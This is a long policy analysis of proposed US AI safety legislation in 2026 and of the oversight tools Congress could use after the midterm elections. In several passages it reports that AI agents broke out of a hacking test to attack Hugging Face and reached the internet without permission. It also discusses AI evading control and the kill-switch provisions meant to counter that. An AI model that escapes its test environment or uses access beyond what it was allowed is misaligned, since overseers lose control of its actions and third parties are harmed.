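A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining which abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and how it decides whether to release a model. It would have to follow this framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did.

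The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the government. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, but a company could follow a weak plan perfectly, so the verifier would judge whether the plan itself is good enough.

The verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a system evading control. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree when weighing benefits such as faster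 medical research against a small chance of disaster.

The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order restricting a model, even one that a company used only internally. The department would send the order and its reasons to four congressional committees within three days. The notice would be unclassified as far as practical, with a classified annex if needed. Obernolte and fellow sponsor Scott Franklin had asked for similar explanations in June, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models.

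The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the June restriction, because officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign governments.

Much of the work would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The official would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers. The bill lets the department charge developers fees to pay for a register of companies, but provides no comparable funding for the rest of the work. Commerce's existing testing centre,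 which has $10 million a year, would be a weak foundation for that work.

### A dangerous discovery under both bills

Suppose one of the largest developers has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. On 1 March, the company's testers find that the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, using details that are not publicly available. The company plans to release the model on 1 April.

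Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company would not have to volunteer this finding, but it would have to hand over relevant information if the Energy Department asked. The department's testers might discover the danger anyway, since use as a weapon is one of the risks they would study. They would send the company a formal report and recommend ways to contain the risk.

The company could then release the model. The bill forbids a release only if the developer has failed to take part in the programme or to supply what the department requested, and it does not require the model to pass. Officials could delay the release by asking for more information, but that is different from a power to block it. Congress might first hear of the danger in the next yearly update, months after the release.

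Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to apply its published framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model with this ability, releasing it would violate the law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The 72-hour reporting rule would probably not apply, because the bill's definition of a critical safety incident does not include finding a dangerous ability in a test.

The company's verifier would be more likely to alert the government. If the discovery led the verifier to conclude that the risk was no longer acceptable, the verifier would have to send Commerce a new report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

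The Secretary could temporarily block the release or allow it only with certain safeguards. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem first. It could request a hearing within ten days of the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show that the evidence supported the restriction. The temporary order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

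Congress would hear about an order within days. If the Secretary decided not to act, the company could release the model with a partly redacted report, provided it had complied with its framework. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a release, but in 2026 that power would have belonged to an official serving a president who called such dangers a hoax.

A smaller developer would have no licensed verifier, so the department might learn of the danger only when the developer published its report on release day. Neither bill would cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous it was.

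This is a serious weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

### A kill switch and a ban

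Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. If Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

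Lieu argued that the government has no planned response between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". Anthropic's experience in June supports him, because the company could comply with an order about foreigners only by switching off two models for everyone. A department able to restrict particular accounts or abilities could act without cutting off every customer.

The two sponsors announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but their draft is dated 13 July, before the attack became public. The bill might not have covered the attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. The government could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company. But the bill applies to companies that make the technology available to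 others and earn money from it, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the attack.

The penalties are large enough to matter even to a rich company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reported that the top penalty for defying a shutdown order would be $20 million a day. That is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for violating an emergency order, although that bill also allows up to ten years in prison for deliberate violations.

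In September, Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written rules and started reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, would count a system as superintelligent if it could match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count a system able to plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. The first criterion is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A court might decide that some existing models already match people at a broad range of tasks, and the ban would then apply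 to ordinary products.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence uses similar language but also requires that a system can work independently for long periods and could change itself in ways that escape human control. Their definition describes the danger better, and it determines only what officials study, not what companies may build.

The bill's penalties include prison for individuals and what Sanders's office called a "corporate death penalty" for companies, as Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*. The office compared them with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense if superintelligence could destroy humanity, since fines would be useless after a catastrophe. But inspectors can look for uranium, whereas permitted and forbidden AI are built with many of the same chips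 and methods. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, without which developers abroad could keep working on superintelligence.

### The Senate draft that few people had seen

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that lobbyists and congressional aides considered a fifth proposal, by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The bill had the support of the Senate majority leader and the chair of the relevant committee. Companies and advocacy groups had already commented on its text, but the senators had not published the text.

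The draft included a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A Senate aide and a lobbyist said the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

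A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without a new law, because what counts as reasonable care changes with the technology. But it leaves companies unsure what they must do until officials or courts decide. Much would also depend on the evidence, since tests by outsiders would be far more useful to Commerce than a company's own account of its precautions.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the draft's strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that it would let the industry police itself. That could happen even if officials had the power to block models, because they might rarely use it if they depended on companies to tell them when something was wrong.

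Anthropic had already contributed to a delay in July. The financial news service Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl News, reported that the company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to obtain injunctions against developers. Commerce had forced two of Anthropic's models offline the month before, so the company had reason to be wary of giving the department another power without strict limits.

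The three senators may not have agreed on the bill's scope either. Cruz wrote on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If he meant only those, the bill would leave out hacking and loss of control, the two dangers in the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether safety work should be public

On 15 September, Trahan spoke at a Washington event that also featured Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. According to Roll Call, she argued that AI safety work should be done in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her bill differs in this respect from Hawley's classified programme and from Trump's June order, which put the National Security Agency in charge.

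If results were published, independent researchers could challenge a company's claims, and members of Congress would have evidence they could cite openly. The FRONTIER Act allows companies to remove sensitive material from their reports if they explain why, and officials can demand the full version.

The bill is less open than Trahan's description suggests. Companies would report safety incidents to Commerce confidentially, and Congress would receive only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2028. The verifiers' reports would become public after redactions, but the versions held by the department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

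Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, another sponsor, called the Hugging Face attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Yet the bill would not require a company to tell the public about a similar attack. OpenAI disclosed this one voluntarily, two days after the alert that uncovered it.

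The reporting rule might have helped earlier, in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have decided that it had nothing to report. The bill would be closer to what Trahan and Houchin described if the reports to Congress included at least the company's name and the type of incident.

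### Preemption

Much of the disagreement concerned preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Obernolte and Trahan first dealt with it in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft they released in June. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

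Under the draft, states could still have regulated how people use AI, including companion chatbots. But it could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer set stricter rules than Congress.

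The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. News reports in September still described its preemption as lasting three years, but the text Obernolte introduced has no time limit. It covers fewer subjects than the June draft. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, or incident reports.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the state laws the bill is aimed at: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under the bill, states could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that violated the new rules.

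Supporters argue that a single standard would be clearer for companies and would protect people in states without an AI law. Opponents worry that some people would have less protection than they do now if the federal law were weak or the Commerce Department barely enforced it. The ban on state incident-reporting rules appears to cover even developers too small for the federal rules, so neither state nor federal law would require them to report incidents.

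Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a position between these two. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and told the Senate on 15 September that it needed strong standards and independent testing. She rejected the "light touch" that Thune wanted. In principle, Democrats could therefore compromise by accepting one national law in return for stricter rules.

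But Democrats who disliked the offer could keep the state laws by refusing it, so they preferred no bill to a weak one. Republicans who wanted few rules could not easily get preemption on its own, because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. Neither side had to settle quickly, though each had something the other wanted.

### How the effort stalled in September

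Congress was still on its summer break when Coxon's resignation alarmed members on 8 September. The resignation seemed to help the Senate bill at first, and Gold's sources thought the three senators might introduce it the following week. OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to put "meaningful action over policy perfection" and said the window for AI policy was open for now.

Prospects for a bill soon faded. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators were again divided over how far to go. Thune had spoken to Klobuchar about their bill that weekend and hoped to introduce it soon, but on 15 September he told reporters he was unsure whether it would gain "any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote because the schedule was tight and the party had other priorities. Several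 senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

Cruz said his committee was working towards a markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. He wondered whether the two parties could agree. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, although she had given feedback before. Cruz's Republican majority on the committee could have approved a bill without her, but most bills need 60 votes in the full Senate, and other Democrats had reason to listen to her.

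Hawley and Blumenthal tried to get a vote on their own bill instead. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted by Solender, they wrote that recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their bill had been in Cruz's committee for almost a year. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on the legislation-tracking website Legisletter, listed no action after the bill was referred there in September 2025.

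House Speaker Johnson kept to his plan for a six-week recess lasting until after the election, and said Congress should not "smother American innovation". The recess made it impossible for the House to pass a bill while public attention was at its highest, though staying in session would not have guaranteed a law. Even Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, doubted that extra weeks in September would be "the catalyst for that". LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed that the act had gone no further than its referral to two committees on the day he introduced it.

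On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

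Trump's opposition gave Republicans a reason not to hurry, but it does not fully explain the delay. The talks had already run into trouble over enforcement and disclosure in July, well before his "hoax" posts. By September, with very few working days left, the negotiators also had to settle how strict the law should be and what would happen to state laws.

None of the five proposals is known to have received a committee vote or a vote in either chamber in November or early December. On 19 November, Hickenlooper was still complaining that the Senate was moving too slowly. The lame-duck session was not over, so a late vote remained possible. Any bill that had not passed when the Congress ended at the beginning of January 2027 would expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

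### How bipartisan the concern is

Seven Republicans, seven Democrats and Sanders were the original sponsors or negotiators of the five proposals. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, and only the superintelligence ban has no known Republican supporter.

This balance is partly deliberate. Sponsors look for a partner from the other party because a bill backed by only one party is unlikely to get 60 votes in the Senate. Fifteen people are fewer than 3% of the 535 members of Congress. The Latta letter in May, signed by 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, is better evidence that concern extends beyond a few committed members, although signing a letter about software flaws commits a member to much less than voting for a law.

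Committee votes would be a better measure of support, but no committee has voted on these proposals. The nearest comparison is from the previous Congress, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier Thune and Klobuchar bill on AI innovation and accountability. That vote suggests the two parties can agree on moderate rules, but it came before the events of 2026 and does not show how many senators would let officials block a model.

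Kight and colleagues found that the alarm in September was mostly among Democrats. Some wanted much stricter rules than the Senate draft seemed to offer. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Most Republican leaders who spoke about AI wanted to leave more to the industry, and they controlled the schedule in both chambers.

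But each party was also divided internally. Among Democrats, Klobuchar was writing a bill with Cruz, a Republican, while Cantwell criticised the light-touch approach. Jeffries praised Trahan's work, although some Democrats disliked her bill's preemption. Among Republicans, Hawley wanted mandatory testing, while Johnson trusted companies to regulate themselves.

Concern about AI is bipartisan, but Democrats feel much more urgency. Enough Republicans support some binding rules to make a compromise plausible. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass and get the president's signature. The September talks failed before it became clear how many members of either party would accept such a compromise.

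## What Congress can compel after the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They sent most of the year's letters about AI, and they will chair the committees when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They will then have ways to get information that do not depend on the administration's goodwill, though each can fail.

### The new majorities

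Democrats had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats by 22 November, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The last Senate race settled was Alaska's. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, reported that the Associated Press called it on 17 November, bringing the Democrats to 56 of the 100 seats. That total includes two independents who sit with the party.

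On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as majority leader (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Schumer will therefore control the Senate's schedule again, as he did when he organised the 2023 briefings.

How much the Democrats can do alone depends on the type of action. The table assumes that all members vote and that every Democrat votes with the party.

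| Action | Republican senators needed | Republican House members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a committee subpoena | None, if the committee votes on it | None |
| Reject a nominee | None | The House has no vote |
| Create a select committee in one chamber | Four, if opponents refuse to end debate | None |
| Pass most bills | Four, to reach 60 votes | None |
| Override a president's veto | Eleven, to reach 67 votes | Up to 32, to reach 290 votes |

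Four Republican senators could realistically support an AI safety law. Hawley wants mandatory testing, Cruz has been negotiating a safety bill, and Banks and Young have written to the administration about the dangers of AI. But they do not all want the same law, and Cruz may insist that it override state laws. Democrats may not stay united either. In September, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Senate Democrat who did not sign a letter about the costs of the Iran war.

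Finding eleven is much harder. Trump promised in September not to support guardrails, so a law with binding rules, unlike an investigation, would probably require him to change his mind or Republicans to defy him.

### What a subpoena can reach

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In the House, most committee chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, if the ranking member withholds consent, the chair can usually ask the committee to vote instead.

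Several likely chairs have already asked questions about AI. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and the Commerce bureau that administers them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026). She could demand the records behind the June restriction on Anthropic's models. Zoe Lofgren of California announced the day after the election that she wanted to chair the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST and therefore the government's AI testing centre (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026)). Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair he used to open his investigation of OpenAI.

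Officials can resist a subpoena for months or years. The president may claim executive privilege, a right to withhold certain internal executive branch communications. If a chamber votes to hold an official in contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials who withheld information on the president's instructions. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena also excludes officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

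The House can sue to enforce a subpoena, but the process is slow. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. McGahn testified in June 2021, behind closed doors and after Trump had left office. If a case about a frontier model took that long, the model would be replaced before the dispute ended.

Companies are easier to compel than the administration. Altman could decline Hawley's invitation to testify, but OpenAI could not claim executive privilege against a subpoena. A committee could also ask the companies for their copies of the administration's unpublished testing framework, since at least three of them commented on a draft. A private nondisclosure agreement would not normally excuse them from complying with a subpoena. The administration could still sue to block disclosure, as the Justice Department did in 1976 to stop AT&T from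 giving a House subcommittee records about wiretaps. The appeals court told the government and the subcommittee to negotiate.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued the administration to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Exemptions for national security and trade secrets could limit what the group obtains.

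### The first fight, over Nvidia

The Democrats' first big technology investigation will probably concern chips rather than dangerous models. On 23 November, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive during a scandal over whether the company had complied with export controls. Its board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the reactions. Jeffries, whom Democrats have chosen as the next House Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, called for a classified Senate briefing and for sworn testimony from Huang, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

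Republicans demanded answers too. John Curtis of Utah asked, "Who in our government weighed in?" The Republican chairs of three House committees said the company's internal investigation and Huang's return did not resolve the national security questions. Kennedy of Louisiana said officials appeared to have knowingly allowed the problem. No request about frontier models drew as many senior Republicans into a public dispute with the administration, which suggests that Republicans will support an investigation more readily when it is about China.

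The affair also showed how much the majority decides. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 30 November 2026) reported that Republicans had excluded the House Intelligence Committee from a briefing with Huang. Several Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision. Lutnick had been due to testify at a Senate Banking hearing on 3 December but was no longer on the witness list. From January, Democrats will make such choices, and Republicans may object to them.

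### Briefings that the law already requires

Congress can also order officials to report by a fixed date, without a separate request. It often does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Because Congress treats the act as a bill that must pass every year, members use it for provisions that might fail alone. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The following five have the clearest reporting duties.

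| Section | What the Pentagon must do | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Form a steering committee on advanced AI | A report by 31 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess the AI models it uses | A briefing within 30 days of each major milestone |
| 1534 | Set up a task force on isolated computing environments for trying out AI | A briefing by 1 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write security requirements for AI contractors | A progress update by 16 June 2026 |
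| 1061 | Report any waiver of its approval rules for autonomous weapons | A written notice within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary |

The steering committee has the broadest task. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), it must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It must forecast how such systems might develop, study what adversaries might do with them, and plan how people could override them. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the committee.

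The idea came from a Republican, Rounds, who introduced a bill for a similar committee in the U.S. Senate in July 2025.

The Pentagon must publish the report in unclassified form, though it may add a classified annex, so any member will be able to quote the published part. The report is due four weeks after the new Congress convenes, so it will be an early test of whether a legal deadline produces better answers than a letter.

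The report may be thin. The steering committee has no staff or budget, and its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon. The law required the department to set it up by 1 April 2026. The department did not have to announce it, and by 30 June there was no public sign that it existed. Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about it in March and requested a staff-level briefing. Hegseth's AI strategy, issued in January, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and a committee of his subordinates may not want to argue the opposite.

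Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could treat the report as its only real job. The committee will continue until the end of 2027, but the law sets no deliverables for the eleven months after the report. They suggest that Congress use hearings, letters and requests for briefings to keep the committee working.

Section 1533 has different weaknesses, in its timing and coverage. The team has until June 2027 to finish its standards and until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, and systems used only for research or testing do not count. An unusually powerful model used by only 40 military hackers could therefore fall outside the required assessment.

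The intelligence provisions of the same act mainly direct officials to write guidance and standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 6601 directs the NSA to produce guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments, much as Kelly and Young had proposed in their 2025 bill. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for AI that intelligence agencies use in classified settings, and section 6604 calls for guidelines on removing DeepSeek from their systems. The intelligence committees can ask to see the results under the agencies' general duty to keep them informed.

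These duties cover AI that the military and spy agencies use or must protect. They don't cover the government's tests of companies' models before release, and this is a large gap. Congress could close it with a sentence or two in the next defence act requiring the NSA to brief named committees on every covered frontier model. Early versions of the fiscal 2027 act dealt with autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Members were still discussing export controls for the act in late November, and there was no sign by early December that it had become law.

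### How a required briefing can fail

The September dispute over Pentagon briefings shows that a legal requirement can bring an official before a committee but cannot ensure that he says much. The defence act required Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, to give the Senate Armed Services Committee a classified briefing on the National Defense Strategy by 15 September. Colby came on 17 September with no opening statement and little to say about the strategy, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026).

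Rounds said afterwards, "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report" (Mascaro and Finley, 2026, *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*). Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, called the session "just sort of dodge and punt". Kaine complained that Colby had responded to yes-or-no questions about his own discussions by promising to reply in writing. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, blamed the Democrats instead and said they had treated Colby with great disrespect.

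The law compelled Colby to appear before the senators, and he was only two days late. Schumer's request for an AI briefing is not known to have led to one. But the law set no penalty for uninformative answers, and the senators could not show the public what Colby had failed to explain because the session was classified.

A requirement to brief Congress would work better if it listed the questions officials must answer. An order to brief Congress "on frontier AI" would invite more evasive answers like Colby's. Officials would find it harder to evade an order to state how many models the NSA had tested, which ones reached the threshold, and what the developers did next. They could still miss the deadline if doing so had no consequences.

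### Money and nominees

Congress can press the executive branch to deliver a required document by withholding money. Section 1509 of the fiscal 2026 act limits spending on a military command network until the Defense Secretary gives Congress a framework for guiding the investment and measuring progress. A similar clause could hold back part of a White House office's budget until the office delivered the AI testing framework.

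Such conditions must be written into law, so they need four Republican senators and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. They work best in a bill the president badly wants. Congress had still not approved the administration's $1.5 trillion defence request for fiscal 2027 in September, so Democrats may have a chance to bargain. But they would have to choose carefully which money to freeze, because freezing funds for the testing itself would leave them less to learn from it.

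Senators can use nominations as leverage without passing a law. Any senator can place a hold, which is a threat to object when the majority leader tries to confirm a nominee quickly. A hold delays a nominee but cannot stop one the majority supports. In 2023, Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, blocked hundreds of military promotions for about ten months over the Pentagon's abortion policy, then gave up without changing it.

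A majority can do more, because its chairs can refuse to hold a hearing on a nominee and Schumer can refuse to schedule a vote. They could, for example, demand the testing framework before considering the next nominee for a senior Commerce post. This would not affect officials already in office, such as Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios. Trump could also fill a vacancy temporarily with an acting official, as he has done at the testing centre, though the director there does not need Senate approval.

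### Plans for a select committee

Many committees share oversight of AI, but none oversees all three of the NSA's tests, Commerce's export controls and AI's effects on jobs. Several Democrats therefore want a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject.

In September, Gallego asked Thune and Schumer for a Senate version that would begin with the new Congress. It would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He argued that Congress did not have to settle the experts' disagreements about timelines and probabilities before responding. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar call that month (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

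Solender reported that Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee if they won the House. Bill Foster of Illinois is also leading the effort. Jeffries was reportedly open to the idea, and a Democratic majority can create the committee without Republican votes. Resistance is more likely to come from Democrats on existing committees, who have waited years to control the subject and would have to share it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that the House and Senate should form a joint committee focused on the danger of AI systems automating AI research.

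A select committee could question the NSA, Commerce and the companies about the same model, and hire technical staff to help members judge the answers. But it could also give leaders an excuse to wait for its recommendations. Unless its founding resolution guaranteed access to classified information, the committee might have to ask the intelligence committees for the information it needed most.

Hickenlooper raised the idea of a new committee again on 19 November, in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to be majority leader. He described it as an addition to the existing committees, not a replacement. He also asked the next leader for a "day-one plan" with support for outside evaluators, protection against hacking and biological risks, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. Three days earlier, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*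 (Gioino, 2026) reported that he wanted to compete with China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are regulated, and that he doubted AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement.

### Calls to act before January

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who sponsored the superintelligence ban with Sanders, has a narrower goal for the new Congress. In November, he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Hickenlooper's position is similar, but he asked only that leaders consider such a ban. The hardest question is what it would prohibit, and neither has publicly settled that. AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, so a ban would have to specify how much human direction makes AI research legal.

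Other Democrats did not want to wait for January. On 25 November, the day after the Axios report on the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, four senators demanded immediate action, according to Mills. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. Kelly wanted safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Van Hollen said Congress had to step up, and Sanders again called for a pause.

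In early December, Sanders went further in a Senate speech, calling AI a national emergency and urging colleagues to take "immediate and bold action" (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)). A senator's declaration has no legal force. Newsweek also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though that does not mean they wanted a pause.

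Republican leaders still controlled both chambers in December, and none of them is known to have taken up these demands. Johnson and Trump had said in September that companies could police themselves. Kelly wants independent examiners, but under the administration's latest response, the 3 December timetable, companies will arrange their own audits. Other Republicans were more open to legislation. In September, Russell Fry of South Carolina founded a caucus with Subramanyam that aims to begin work on a federal framework and give small AI businesses a say in it.
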